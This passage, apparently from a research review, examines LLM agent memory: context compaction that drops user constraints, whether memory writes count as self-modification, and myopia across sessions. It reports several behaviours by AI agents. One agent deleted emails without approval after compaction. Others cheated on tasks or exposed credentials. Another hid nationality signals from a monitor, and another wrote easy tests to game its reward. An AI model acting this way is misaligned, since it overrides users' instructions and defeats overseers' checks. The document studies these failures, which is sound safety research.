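Their smaller model, Qwen3-4B, completed 87.6 per cent of a set of simulated household tasks, compared with 81.0 per cent when trained with compaction but without this reward. On a simulated shopping site, adding compaction to ordinary training lowered the model's score from 82.9 to 77.1, and adding the new reward raised it to 84.4. Xue and colleagues attribute the drop to a cold start, in which a model that begins by writing poor summaries gets few successes to learn from.

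Three turns is a short test, though. If the assistant spends them looking up addresses, the salesperson's condition doesn't affect what it does, so a summary without the condition would score just as well. Both methods also use the model's own behaviour as the standard, so a summary can drop the condition without scoring worse if the assistant was already ignoring it. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that their reward doesn't correct unsafe tendencies the model already has, and recommend safety constraints that compaction can't compress.

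### Letting the model choose the moment

Compaction is less of an imposition if the model can decide when it happens. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Compacting Language Model Agents*, built a harness called SelfCompact that asks the model at regular intervals whether to compact. Under a short list of criteria, the model should compact when it has finished part of the problem, and wait if it is in the middle of a derivation or stuck. If it decides to wait, the harness removes the question and the answer from the context, and the model continues as before.

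A badly timed summary can make an agent lose a correct answer. On a set of competition mathematics problems, a small model that summarised at fixed intervals changed its answer from wrong to right 1,486 times and from right to wrong 1,009 times. Skipping the summary whenever the current answer was right would have raised accuracy from 41.4 to 52.9 per cent. No real agent could follow that rule, because it would need to know the correct answer already, but the result shows how much good timing could improve accuracy. SelfCompact reached 45.5 per cent without any training.

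Across three search agents, SelfCompact raised average accuracy by roughly 9 to 10 points over no compaction, at about half the cost. When GLM-4.7-Flash could summarise at any point, without the list of criteria, its average accuracy was 41.0 per cent, about the same as with fixed intervals. With the full method, it was 46.4 per cent. Letting the model choose the moment makes compaction look more like an ordinary action, but the harness still controls when the model gets that choice, and a model that never chose to compact would eventually fill its context window.

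### Why benchmark scores hide the losses

Compaction makes some agents considerably less accurate. Zhang and colleagues compared an agent that kept its full history with the same agent summarising its own history at 32,000 tokens. Summarising lowered its score from 0.52 to 0.44 on DeepSearchQA, a set of research questions, and from 0.63 to 0.56 on SWE-bench Verified. With SumOne's summaries, it scored 0.48 and 0.59, at about a quarter of the cost of keeping the full history.

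Salle and colleagues found much smaller effects in stronger models on longer tasks. They ran four models from early 2026 in one harness, OpenCode, and set compaction to begin at different points between 160,000 and 380,000 tokens. The agents had to reproduce machine-learning papers, rebuild existing programs from scratch, or train a small language model. At the lowest setting, the two GPT models compacted between 15 and 28 times per run on average. Yet Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 scored about the same at every setting. Gemini 3.1 Pro hardly ever filled its window, so its runs barely tested compaction. Only GPT-5.3-Codex clearly did worse with earlier compaction, scoring 0.38 on the paper task at the lowest setting and about 0.60 at 260,000 tokens and above.

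Better procedures didn't help much either. Salle and colleagues saved the complete history to a file and told the agent where to find it, so that in principle nothing was lost. The two models with larger context windows scored about the same as before, and GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. Using a cheaper model, Claude Haiku 4.5, to write the summaries made no clear difference to Claude Opus 4.6 but lowered GPT-5.4 from 0.59 to 0.43, so a summariser that works for one agent may not work for another.

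They attribute the stable scores to benchmarks that are unusually well suited to compaction. The goal never changes, no user interrupts, and the agent's work sits in files that it can read again. An agent that has forgotten which functions it has written can open the program and look. The main comparison covered only three papers and two programs, so modest losses could have gone unnoticed. But they could test their explanation, because if it is right, compaction should do the most damage to information that exists only in the context.

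### Instructions that disappear

One test used the program-rebuilding task, whose prompt contains three rules against cheating: the agent must not copy the original program, must not use the internet, and must write its own implementation. OpenCode doesn't carry the prompt over after compaction, so a rule survives only if the summary restates it. On average, the first summary dropped 0.92 of the three rules, the tenth 1.93 and the thirtieth 2.65. The instruction to summarise explicitly asked for constraints that should persist.

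On average, GPT-5.3-Codex dropped 2.73 rules per summary, GPT-5.4 dropped 1.76 and Claude Opus 4.6 dropped 0.51. About one rule in three was still there after ten summaries. Almost none would have been left if every summary had lost the same share of the remaining rules as the first one did. A rule that gets into one summary probably has a good chance of being copied into the next. Losing the rules doesn't explain why some agents cheated, because the cheating began before the first compaction.

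Salle and colleagues took 44 recorded programming sessions with real users and listed 269 requirements that the users had stated before a compaction. The next summary kept 81 per cent of them. It lost only 6.2 per cent of the requirements about what to build, but 35.9 per cent of the instructions about how to work and 36.8 per cent of the limits on what the agent could touch. They had predicted this pattern because a half-built feature leaves traces in the code, while an instruction to leave a folder alone usually doesn't. They also suspect that a model writing a summary concentrates on what it needs to continue, and it can continue without a record of what it was told not to do.

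*Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) reports heavier losses. It tests instructions about how to carry out a task, varying their content, how strongly the user words them and where they appear in the conversation. In one group of tests, at most 28.6 per cent of the instructions survived. Salle and colleagues' figure of 81 per cent is higher partly because it includes requirements about features, which are easier to keep, but their instructions about how to work still survived 64 per cent of the time. The rest of the gap must come from differences in the models, the harnesses or the tests, so neither study's figure is a reliable estimate for agents in general.

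In the best-known case, from February 2026, an agent deleted a researcher's email, reportedly after compaction had lost an instruction. *Lost in Context Compaction* describes an experiment prompted by Chandonnet's news report about a deletion of this kind. A user asks an agent to suggest emails for deletion and adds, "Don't act until I tell you to." The agent complies at first. Compaction then produces a summary that omits this condition and describes the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user tells the agent to continue, it deletes ten emails without approval. The experiment shows that compaction can cause such a deletion, but not that it caused the one in February.

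Someone who read the summary in time could have prevented the deletion. Most of these systems write summaries in ordinary language, and Li, Zhang and colleagues point out that people can inspect and override them, which is much harder with methods that compress a model's internal activity. A developer who runs the harness can log every summary, as Salle and colleagues did, but whether a user sees one depends on the product.

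Reading the summary may not reveal what it omits, however. "Delete promotional and spam emails" looks like a sensible description of the task to anyone who doesn't remember the condition. Salle and colleagues could detect the losses only because they checked each summary against a list of the user's original requests.

### Forgetting, or a changed environment

Suppose the summary drops the salesperson's condition with probability 0.2, and an assistant that can't see the condition sends an email without asking with probability 0.9. If an assistant that can see the condition always asks before sending, the probability of an unapproved email is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18.

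On the inside framing, the assistant forgot what the salesperson had said and then acted on an incomplete memory. On the outside framing, it had no memory to lose. It took an action that removed her condition from its environment, and later responded normally to what it found there. The second description sounds more like misconduct, but neither implies that the assistant meant to remove the condition.

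Moving the boundary doesn't move the fault here, whereas with the cart's unreliable bit it moved the fault from the environment to the agent. The harness copies the summary faithfully, and the model is responsible for both the 0.2 and the 0.9 wherever the boundary lies. The fault moves only if something other than the model writes the summary. If SumOne had dropped the condition, the outside framing would attribute the 0.2 to the environment, and the assistant would have acted reasonably on bad information. On the inside framing, the summariser is part of the agent's memory, so the agent would have forgotten again.

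The harness can copy the user's instructions word for word into every new context, and this remedy is the same whether external memory is treated as part of the agent or part of its environment. The copying can be described as giving the agent a memory it can't lose or, if memory belongs to the environment, as making one part of that environment read-only.

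## Whether writing to memory is self-modification

The usual examples of self-modification in AI safety are drastic, such as a program rewriting its own source code. Saving a customer's contact preference hardly seems to belong in the same category, but there is a simple argument that it does:

1. An agent's policy is whatever maps its present input to an action.
2. If the agent has a memory store, this map depends on what the store contains.
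3. The agent changes the contents when it writes to the store.
4. So the agent changes its own policy when it writes to the store.

### Testing the premises

Premise 1 is ambiguous, because "present input" may or may not include the text the agent has just retrieved. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) gives the agent's action as

aₜ = π_θ(xₜ, R(Mₜ, xₜ), gₜ)

where θ stands for the weights, xₜ for a new input such as a user's message, Mₜ for the store, R for retrieval and gₜ for the current goals. If the input is everything the model receives, the map is π_θ, which depends only on the weights. Premise 2 is then false, and a write modifies nothing. If the input is only xₜ, the map also includes the store, and a write can change it. For example, the Acme note might raise the probability that a request to contact Acme produces an email from 0.5 to 0.95. But the probability of an email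 given both the request and the note was 0.95 all along.

Even on the wider reading, writing a note that no search ever finds does not change the map. But if "policy" means the weights and the store themselves, rather than the map they produce, every write modifies the policy, including that one.

Premise 3 depends on whether the agent includes the application that carries out the write. When a colleague edits the Acme file, the assistant's behaviour changes, but the assistant didn't cause the change.

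Some researchers include memory in the policy. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, list the model, memory, tools and workflow as the policy's parameters. Liu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Exploratory Memory-Augmented LLM Agent via Hybrid On- and Off-Policy Optimization*, train a model that writes tips for itself after each attempt at a task. They call changes to the tips "non-parametric updates" and use them alongside ordinary updates to the weights. In one form of their training, the model acts with the tips in view, and the weight update then makes its successful actions more likely without them, so the behaviour gradually stops depending on the tips. If that change to the weights modifies the policy, then adding tips that had the same effect on behaviour arguably modified it too.

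### The objection that all learning would count

The obvious reply is that the tips affect behaviour only by appearing in the context window, as a user's message or a search result does. If they modify the policy, then so does everything else the agent observes, and every observation counts as self-modification.

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) avoids this result by defining a policy as a map from the agent's entire history to its next action. Under this definition, as under Abel and colleagues', even an agent that is still learning, for example by Q-learning, has one fixed policy. So does an assistant whose notes depend only on its history. Its policy has always been to email Acme after hearing that Acme prefers email. The definition is consistent, and it rules out self-modification by ordinary writes even on the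 inside framing. But it would also imply that a person's entire education leaves their policy unchanged.

*Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012), by contrast, treats an agent's memory and code as together defining its policy, and suggests that the next policy might be the old one with the latest observation written into it. In this model, the agent proposes its next policy and the environment produces the actual one, much as an application carries out a model's request to write to memory. This view is also consistent, but if recording an observation is self-modification, learning that an agent modifies itself is no cause for concern. The term is useful as a warning only if it covers a narrower class of changes.

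### Persistence, initiation and content

Self-modification could include only changes that outlast the session. This excludes most observations, but it counts a trivial note that stays on disk and excludes a summary that guides hours of work within one session. How long a note lasts may also depend on what it contains. *The Missing Knowledge Layer in Cognitive Architectures for AI Agents* (2026) argues that a factual claim should stay in memory until newer evidence replaces it, while a record of an experience should fade unless it becomes a lasting habit.

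Self-modification could instead include only changes the agent initiates. This gives the "self" in the term a clear meaning and excludes the colleague's edit. However, many harnesses save memories automatically or control when the model writes, so it can be hard to identify a decision the agent made. Who initiated a change matters for assigning responsibility, but a note affects a later session in the same way whoever wrote it.

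The third possibility is to look at what the agent writes. Sumers and colleagues distinguish stored experiences and facts from procedural memory, which holds the agent's ways of doing things. They consider writing new procedures significantly riskier, because it can introduce bugs or let an agent subvert its designers' intentions. Facts, standing instructions and code affect later behaviour in different ways.

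The Acme preference is a fact that the model can weigh against whatever else is in the context. *The Memory Trust Gap* (2026) tested what happens when an outdated note contradicts an authoritative tool. A model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the outdated answer 19 per cent of the time, while the rate was 0 per cent for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters.

*Remembering More, Risking More* (Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a standing instruction. A user asks a programming agent for a script that checks whether some services are working, and the agent saves a note describing the workflow. When the user asks for the check in a later session, the agent retrieves the note, follows it and exposes login credentials. The note had more influence than a fact would because it specified what to do. But the model still carried out the steps, and it could have hidden the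 credentials.

Code leaves the model less opportunity to intervene. In one of Shao and colleagues' tests, an agent writes a tool that unpacks archive files and saves it for reuse. If the tool doesn't check the file paths in the next archive, a path that leads outside the intended folder can make it overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. The model decides whether to run the tool but can't influence it while it runs. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (2026) also describes agents as executing stored skills directly, without repeating the slower reasoning. Saving code is therefore the closest of the three to self-modification in the ordinary sense.

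Across 25 cases of this kind, each built around a different vulnerability, eight models behaved unsafely in an average of 65.5 per cent of trials. The saved tool was vulnerable in 34.5 per cent of trials, and in another 31 per cent the tool was sound but the agent used it without necessary checks. These figures don't show how much of the danger comes from saving the tool, because a model writing fresh code might make the same mistakes.

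The distinction between facts and instructions is less reliable. Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds, with fixed weights and a growing memory of past cases, and gave it ten test requests every ten rounds. Its safety was stable until round 60, when it collapsed. A few rounds earlier, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. The record of that refund was accurate, but the agent had begun to use it as a rule that granting refunds earns high ratings.

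### Judging a change by present or future goals

Everitt and colleagues ask which changes a rational agent would choose to make to itself. In their model, every action combines an action on the world with a choice of the next policy. This resembles the augmented POMDP, which pairs an action with a memory write. A utility function that scores histories represents the agent's goals, and the agent may be able to change it too.

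"Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents" compares three kinds of agent. A hedonistic agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then. An ignorant agent uses its present utility function but doesn't expect modifying itself to change its behaviour. A realistic agent also uses its present utility function, but correctly predicts how modifying itself would change its behaviour.

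Suppose an assistant keeps its goals in an editable file. At present it counts a customer's reply as a success, and its next email has a 0.6 probability of getting one. It could edit the file so that sending any email counts as a success. It would then write carelessly, and the probability of a reply would fall to 0.2. Considering only the next email, the three agents would value the options as follows:

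| Agent | Value of leaving the file alone | Value of editing it | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | 0.6 | 1 | Edits the file |
| Ignorant | 0.6 | 0.6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 0.6 | 0.2 | Leaves it alone |

Everitt and colleagues prove general versions of these results. A hedonistic agent does best by adopting a utility function that gives every outcome the maximum score. An ignorant agent has no reason to avoid changes that damage it. If a realistic agent starts with an optimal policy, every policy it later adopts will also be optimal by its original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already shown that an agent that modifies itself only for a strict gain wouldn't change its utility function. The newer theorem holds no matter how the agent breaks ties. A realistic agent also resists correction if its designers gave it the wrong goals, which is a disadvantage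 for safety.

The general lesson applies to memory stores. An agent reliably avoids harmful notes only if it foresees their effect on its behaviour and judges that effect by its present goals. The guarantee is harder to transfer because it depends on the agent knowing which policy each change would produce. A language model can only guess how a later session will use a sentence, so the programming agent that saved the workflow note was closer to an ignorant agent than a realistic one. The formal model also assumes that an agent can always keep its present policy, which isn't true if the harness saves memories automatically.

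The model also assumes modification independence, meaning that an agent's observations don't depend on how it has modified itself. If users can read the notes, the agent may observe their reactions, and the assumption then fails. If memory counts as part of the environment, the assumption fails even for a private store, because the notes themselves are observations. The model also excludes changes made by anyone other than the agent, and its guarantee covers only the course of action the agent actually follows.

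Everitt and colleagues distinguish an agent that changes its goals from one that tampers with its observations, such as a chess player that alters the program reporting the result. Their theorem covers only changes to the agent, so it applies to the false record in the gravity domain only if memory is part of the agent. An agent that correctly predicted its reward would avoid that record whether or not memory is part of the agent.

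### Memory that the environment can alter

In *Memory Issues of Intelligent Agents*, Orseau and Ring consider an agent whose code is fixed but whose memory the environment can rewrite, similar to a language model with an editable store. At each step, the environment gives the agent what is supposed to be its full history, and the agent has no other information to use.

A deterministic agent can sometimes detect a forged record by working out what it would have done at each point. If a recorded action differs, the record is false. But this check fails if the environment lets the agent act for 100 steps, deletes the last 50 from the record and changes the final remaining observation. The agent would have taken every action still in the record, so it finds no mismatch. The environment can repeat this indefinitely.

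A reliable clock would reveal the missing steps, but Orseau and Ring argue that it wouldn't protect every agent. Some agents that maximise reward or predictive accuracy eventually become predictable, and the environment can then write false histories of the right length. An agent that seeks knowledge about its environment is harder to predict, so the environment could fool it only a finite number of times. They argue for these claims about agents with clocks but don't fully prove them.

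They do prove that random behaviour can help. Suppose an agent has two actions, and the environment keeps the agent's memory unchanged until the agent takes a different action from the one it took on the second step. A deterministic agent keeps seeing the same memory, so it repeats the same action and never earns a reward. An agent that chooses by coin flip earns a reward about half the time.

Language-model agents share this vulnerability, but the check is much less useful to them. Language models usually sample their outputs, so an unlikely action in the record is suspicious but doesn't prove forgery. Orseau and Ring leave the case of stochastic policies open. Many notes, such as the one about Acme, also record no action, so the check can't be applied to them.

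### Experiments with growing memories

Several recent experiments keep a model's weights fixed and measure how its behaviour changes as its memory grows. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of software bugs and distil strategies from its attempts, then asked it to write harmful programs with those strategies in its context. Its refusal rate fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share of harmful requests that succeeded rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The comparison doesn't show whether the strategies themselves caused the change or whether any similar coding text would have had the same effect.

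They also wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance, each with a history of actions and the feedback they received. In one medical case, an agent with a record of successfully reassuring users told someone who had been shot to breathe deeply. Seven models gave unsafe responses in about 72 per cent of cases on average, and in none without the memories. Because the experimenters wrote the histories by hand, these results show how strongly memory can affect a model's behaviour, but not how often it would lead to unsafe responses in ordinary use.

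Al-Tawaha and colleagues studied memory that accumulates through ordinary use, with no attacker. They saved copies of an office assistant's memory after every 200 interactions and gave each copy the same 40 requests. They counted a violation as memory-induced only if the assistant behaved safely on the same request without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to a retrieved item. Violations usually increased as memory grew. The rate reached about 30 to 50 per cent on simulated medical and university correspondence with memory designs that searched widely through old material, but stayed at roughly 10 to 20 per cent with a design that favoured recent messages.

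Those rates are too high because an automated judge flagged many harmless responses. In a sample, a human reviewer confirmed only 81 of the 161 memory-induced violations the judge had flagged. The upward trend is more reliable, since the judge's mistakes didn't appear to depend on how much was in memory. Shuffling past interactions generally left the trend in place, so the accumulated content mattered more than its order.

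Al-Tawaha and colleagues then gave programming agents up to 20,000 tokens of routine developer conversations in memory, planted recognisable fake credentials, and checked whether the agents exposed them. Violations increased as memory grew in all seven combinations of model and software. There were only 20 test requests. With the most memory, GPT-5.4 committed violations in two of them (10 per cent) on one platform and six (30 per cent) on another.

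Memory can also make an agent less competent. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested seven published memory systems, and each fell below its own peak performance in at least one setting. Four capable models that could inspect, revise and delete their own notes also improved at first and then declined, and DeepSeek V4 Pro ended up worse than it was without memory. Padding the prompt to about 790,000 tokens changed accuracy by less than 4 percentage points, so length alone doesn't explain the decline.

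*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) examined 355 failures by agents using memory on tasks they had solved three times out of three without it. A language model acting as judge traced 52 per cent of the failures to a memory item the agent had followed. The item was wrong in 20 per cent of all cases. In the other memory-related failures, the agent misused a valid item, applied it where it didn't belong or overlooked a better one. The judge found no link to memory in the remaining 48 per cent, so memory doesn't cause every failure in a run that uses it.

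Telling a model to trust its memory less helps somewhat. When Shao and colleagues instructed the coding agent to treat memories as references and decide for itself, its refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original 99.4. *Useful Memories Become Faulty* reports that an automatically improved prompt, which told the model to distrust its memory, recovered part of the lost performance.

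These results suggest that we could also decide which writes count as self-modification by measuring how broadly they change behaviour. The Acme note affects how the assistant handles one customer. The coding strategies came from fixing bugs, yet they accompanied a large change in how the agent responded to harmful requests. An experimenter can measure this by giving the agent the same varied requests before and after a write, without first deciding whether the store is part of the agent.

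### What a test with an empty store can establish

A safety test with an empty memory store covers only one possible condition of the deployed agent. If memory is part of the agent, the test covers the agent's starting state. If memory is part of the environment, the test covers the whole agent, but in an environment that will change as soon as the agent saves a note. The coding agent's 99.4 per cent refusal rate was accurate for an empty store but a poor predictor of its behaviour after three rounds of work.

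Developers therefore need to test the agent with realistic memories of different sizes. Al-Tawaha and colleagues' method is a good model because it uses the same requests each time and doesn't save them to memory, so the test doesn't alter what it measures. Developers also need to test the agent without memory, because violations can accumulate for other reasons. When Al-Tawaha and colleagues ran an assistant on real Enron emails from the period before the company's collapse, violations accumulated with and without memory, partly because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

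One test with a full store isn't enough either, since a single new memory can have a large effect. Shao and colleagues' customer-service agent would have passed at round 50 and failed at round 60. But the test with an empty store remains useful after deployment, because the weights haven't changed. If the memories cause trouble, a developer can clear the store and return the agent to the condition in which it passed, though this also deletes everything useful it had saved.

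## Episode boundaries and myopia when memory persists

In reinforcement learning, a reset normally clears an agent's memory after every episode, and most claims about episodes and short-sighted agents assume this. Deployed agents, however, usually keep their notes from one session to the next.

### The reset condition

Let H stand for everything that happened in earlier episodes, and let μ and η again be the starting distributions of the environment and the memory. An episode begins with a reset if, for every possible H,

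p(s₀, m₀ | H) = μ(s₀) · η(m₀)

Knowing the whole history would then not help anyone predict the start of the next episode. The memory doesn't have to start empty. A developer could load the same product manual into it before every episode, or pick one of several manuals at random, and the condition would still hold.

Episodes are not independent if the memory store survives between them, because the initial memory m₀ is then whatever the previous episode left behind. Suppose Acme is equally likely to prefer email or phone, and the assistant records the preference in a file on Monday and reads it in a new session on Thursday. Over many such pairs of sessions, half of the Thursday sessions start with "email" in the file. But given what Acme said on Monday, the probability of finding "email" there is either 1 or 0.

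If external memory is part of the environment, then memory that persists between episodes means nobody reset the environment, which sounds like a mistake in the experiment. If it is part of the agent, then the agent carried over from one episode to the next, which sounds normal because the weights of any agent in training do so too. Either way, the sessions are no longer repeated draws from one distribution. Even a fixed policy has no single expected return per session, because its score depends on earlier sessions.

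Huo and colleagues make the condition a rule for AtomMem. They distinguish its store, which starts empty, from memory that accumulates experience across tasks. *Learning Evolving Latent Strategies for Multi-Agent Language Systems without Model Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes a system with memory that accumulates in this way. At the end of each episode, the system averages numerical representations of the agent's reflections into one list of 3,077 numbers and adds it to a pool. When a new episode begins, it retrieves the most similar past experiences and adds them to the prompt. The paper calls the result "long-term learning", although the model's weights never change.

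The word "episode" normally covers both the period over which training adds up reward and the period between two resets. These periods can differ when a memory store persists. If no one clears the store between Monday and Thursday, both days belong to one long episode between resets, which lasts until someone does. They can still be separate episodes for reward, because training can stop adding up reward on Monday evening.

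### Tasks that outlast a context window

Context compaction separates the episode from the context window in a similar way. In *CompactionRL*, credit for the final reward reached the earlier summaries, so the episode was the whole task. A training system can also split a trajectory into single calls, as MiniMax does, and still credit each call with the final result. Splitting the data shortens the agent's horizon only if credit also stops at each split.

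*Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory* (2026) describes a safeguard that keeps a running memory of an agent's session and uses it to judge each turn. When training rewarded a memory update only for the judgement on the same turn, the updates became myopic. They dropped details that were irrelevant at the time but critical later, such as early signs of an attack that only became exploitable several turns afterwards. The remedy is to also give each update credit for the later judgements it contributed to, with the credit shrinking exponentially over turns. If the credit halved at every turn, a judgement three turns later would count for an eighth as much as an immediate one.

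The same question arises within a single call. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023), a report on whether AI systems might fake good behaviour during training, points out that transformers can learn to compute things at one token that help them predict later ones. Treating each token as an episode would wrongly imply that training never pushes the model to think beyond the current token.

### Three meanings of "myopic"

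Safety researchers are interested in myopia because an agent that gives no weight to what happens after its episode has no reason of its own to prepare for it, for instance by gaining influence or hiding its intentions. But a claim that a system is myopic can mean any of three things:

- **Myopic objective:** the score that the designers specify, or that the agent itself pursues, counts nothing beyond a stated limit.
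- **Myopic training credit:** training adjusts each action only in response to rewards that arrive before the limit.
- **Myopic behaviour:** the agent doesn't give up reward before the limit in exchange for reward after it.

None of these guarantees the others. The designers of the shadow memory wanted good judgements throughout a session, so their objective was far-sighted, but the simple version of their training gave myopic credit. *Open Problems with Myopia*, a forum post, makes a related distinction between myopic training and "myopic cognition", which concerns what the agent is internally trying to maximise. Myopic training might produce myopic cognition but doesn't guarantee it.

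The post also describes how a myopic objective could lead to far-sighted behaviour. Pressing a button earns an agent 1 point in the current episode and loses it 10 in the next. An agent that values only the current episode might reason that the agent in the previous episode thought exactly as it does. If both press, the current episode is worth 1 − 10 = −9, and if neither does, it is worth 0. The agent therefore leaves the button alone, just as an agent that cared about the next episode would.

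A memory store could undermine this reasoning. If the agent can read what happened in the previous episode, it already knows whether it has lost the 10 points, and its own choice gives it no more evidence about that. Pressing then gains 1 point either way. In this case, more memory could make an agent's behaviour more short-sighted, although an agent that follows a policy it would have chosen in advance might still not press.

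### A note that costs one point and earns three

Suppose an assistant works in two sessions and would earn a reward of 10 in each. During the first, it can spend time writing a note that would help in the second.

| Choice in the first session | Reward in first session | Reward in second session | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No note | 10 | 10 | 20 |
| Write the note | 9 | 13 | 22 |

If only the current session counts, writing the note gives a reward of 9 and not writing it gives 10, so the assistant doesn't write it. If both sessions count equally, the totals are 22 and 20, so it writes the note. If a reward in the second session counts γ times as much as one in the first, writing the note is better when 9 + 13γ > 10 + 10γ, that is, when γ > 1/3.

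Where we draw the boundary between agent and environment doesn't affect any of this. The note improves the environment on the outside framing and the agent on the inside framing, but the agent earns 13 either way. The rewards depend on which of the two possible courses of events occurs, and those are the same on both framings.

Whether the word "myopic" applies can change. The table shows whether an assistant that writes the note is myopic under each of three possible wordings.

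| Wording of "myopic" | Inside framing | Outside framing |
|---|---|---|
| Gives up no reward in this session for reward in a later one | False | False |
| Does nothing to change the environment of a later session | True | False |
| Does nothing to change the agent that acts in a later session | False | True |

A safety claim should therefore use the wording about rewards and specify the limit, because "myopic with respect to the episode" isn't precise enough. If an episode ends only at a reset, both sessions belong to the same episode, and an assistant that writes the note to earn 22 is myopic with respect to the episode but not the session.

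An assistant that counts only the current session may still write a note to disk, so the note doesn't show that the assistant values later sessions. If writing the note didn't lower its score for the current session, the assistant would be indifferent and might write it. It might also have a reason within the session, such as an instruction to use its memory. If following that instruction were worth 2 points, writing the note would earn 9 + 2 = 11 points, more than the 10 points for not writing it.

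### Selection across episodes

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) report the best-known experiments on accidental far-sightedness, which used far simpler learners than today's agents. They studied systems that can improve their future scores by changing the inputs they will receive. They call an incentive "present" if a behaviour would raise performance, "revealed" if the learner would come to adopt that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and "pursued" if the learner does adopt it. A present incentive that the learner would never act on is "hidden". Their experiments test whether an incentive to improve performance at later steps stays hidden from a learner meant to optimise only the current step.

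In one test, an agent repeatedly plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous choice.

| Previous action | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns half a point more now and lowers the reward at the next step by a full point. An agent that always defects earns −0.5 per step, while one that always cooperates earns 0. The previous action acts like one bit of memory that survives from step to step, although the agent can't read it. Cooperating resembles writing the note, because the agent gives up some reward now and benefits later.

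The basic learner used REINFORCE with a discount factor of 0, so each update responded only to the current reward. It learned to defect, as intended. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20 per cent with copies of learners from the best 20 per cent. Although each learner's own updates were still myopic, the learners often began to cooperate, especially in large populations with short intervals between replacements.

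Cooperation appeared even though the selection ranked learners only by their reward on the last step of the interval, without adding up rewards over time. It appeared even when an interval was one step long. Krueger and colleagues suggest that a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its latest reward tends to be higher. The same could happen with the note if a developer compared several versions of an assistant, each with its own store, by their rewards in the second session alone. The versions that wrote the note would score 13 and the others 10.

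Two further experiments separated the possible causes. In the first, the outer process was REINFORCE, which maximised the total reward over an interval, and the agent cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step. This supports the idea that an outer process can introduce a longer horizon. The second used no outer process, only Q-learning with a discount factor of 0, and the agent still cooperated 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs.

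The Q-learning result comes from a misleading correlation. The agent estimates the value of each action by averaging its past rewards. If each action followed cooperation and defection equally often, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But an agent that keeps repeating itself mostly defects after defecting, which earns −0.5, and cooperates after cooperating, which earns 0. If it repeats each action with probability p, defecting averages 0.5 − p and cooperating averages p − 1. Cooperation therefore looks better once p is above 0.75, and the agent behaves as if it valued future rewards even though it gives them no weight.

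A second test used prediction instead of rewards. The learner had to guess two random numbers that were each 0 on average, so the best guess was 0 for both. Guessing more than 0.5 for one of them removed the randomness from the other on the next step. This added at least 0.25 to the expected squared error on the current step but reduced it on the next. With ordinary training, the guesses stayed near 0, but population-based training often led to guesses above 0.5.

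Krueger and colleagues' remedy, context swapping, moves learners among several copies of the environment so that a different learner benefits from each investment. This reduced cooperation to near its original level in most cases, though it still reached 20 per cent with ten learners and one-step intervals. It didn't work well in a simulated news service, where population-based training made recommendations more accurate but also caused larger changes in users' interests and the mix of users. For agents with notes, context swapping would mean giving each agent another agent's store after every session. This would weaken selection for note-writing, but an assistant for one customer would then read notes about another customer.

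These experiments show that myopic updates don't guarantee myopic behaviour, but they don't measure how strong the effect is in modern training. Carlsmith expects that an outer selection process may often exert much weaker pressure than the weight updates. In the two-session example, every update based on the first session alone favours not writing the note, and occasional selection between versions would have to outweigh all of those updates.

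### Language models that leave a text for their next step

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, tested myopic training credit on a language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Their concern was reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want. They aimed to prevent hacks that need several steps, such as an early step that makes a later check easier to pass. Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action for its own reward plus the rewards that follow. Their method, also called MONA, drops the later rewards and adds an overseer's opinion:

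π(s) = argmax [rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)]

Here argmax picks the action a with the highest total, rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the action will help later. In the two-session example, an overseer who thought the note would be worth 3 points later could add them as approval immediately. Writing the note would then score 9 + 3 = 12, against 10 for not writing it, so a myopic learner would write it. If the overseer saw no use for the note, writing it would score only 9, and the learner wouldn't write it however much it would have helped.

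One of their experiments comes close to testing a memory. The model received a loan application and rewrote it without the applicant's nationality. It then used only the rewritten text to decide whether to grant the loan, much as an agent continues from its own summary after compaction. In the artificial data, nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so only 70 per cent of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

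With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to covertly signal an applicant's nationality through its description of their finances. It called a Welsh applicant's finances healthy but described identical figures with more doubt when the applicant was English. The monitor rarely flagged anything, but the decisions scored higher than they could have without knowledge of the nationality. When Farquhar and colleagues changed only the nationality on each application, the model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA reached about the best score possible without that knowledge, and changing the nationality had little effect on its performance.

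A second experiment gave a similar result. The model wrote tests for a programming task and then a program to pass them. Ordinary training led it to write tests that were correct but too easy, and then poor programs. With MONA, it scored lower on its own tests but higher on good tests that it hadn't seen.

The approval has to come from a prediction rather than from observing what happens next. In another version of the loan experiment, Farquhar and colleagues calculated approval by giving the rewritten text to a frozen copy of the model and scoring its decision. The training was still myopic, but the hidden signals came back because the reward for the first step again depended on what a reader could get out of the text. By the same reasoning, a developer who scored each memory write by a later reader's success would reward any code that the reader understood. Several training methods for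 memory score writes this way.

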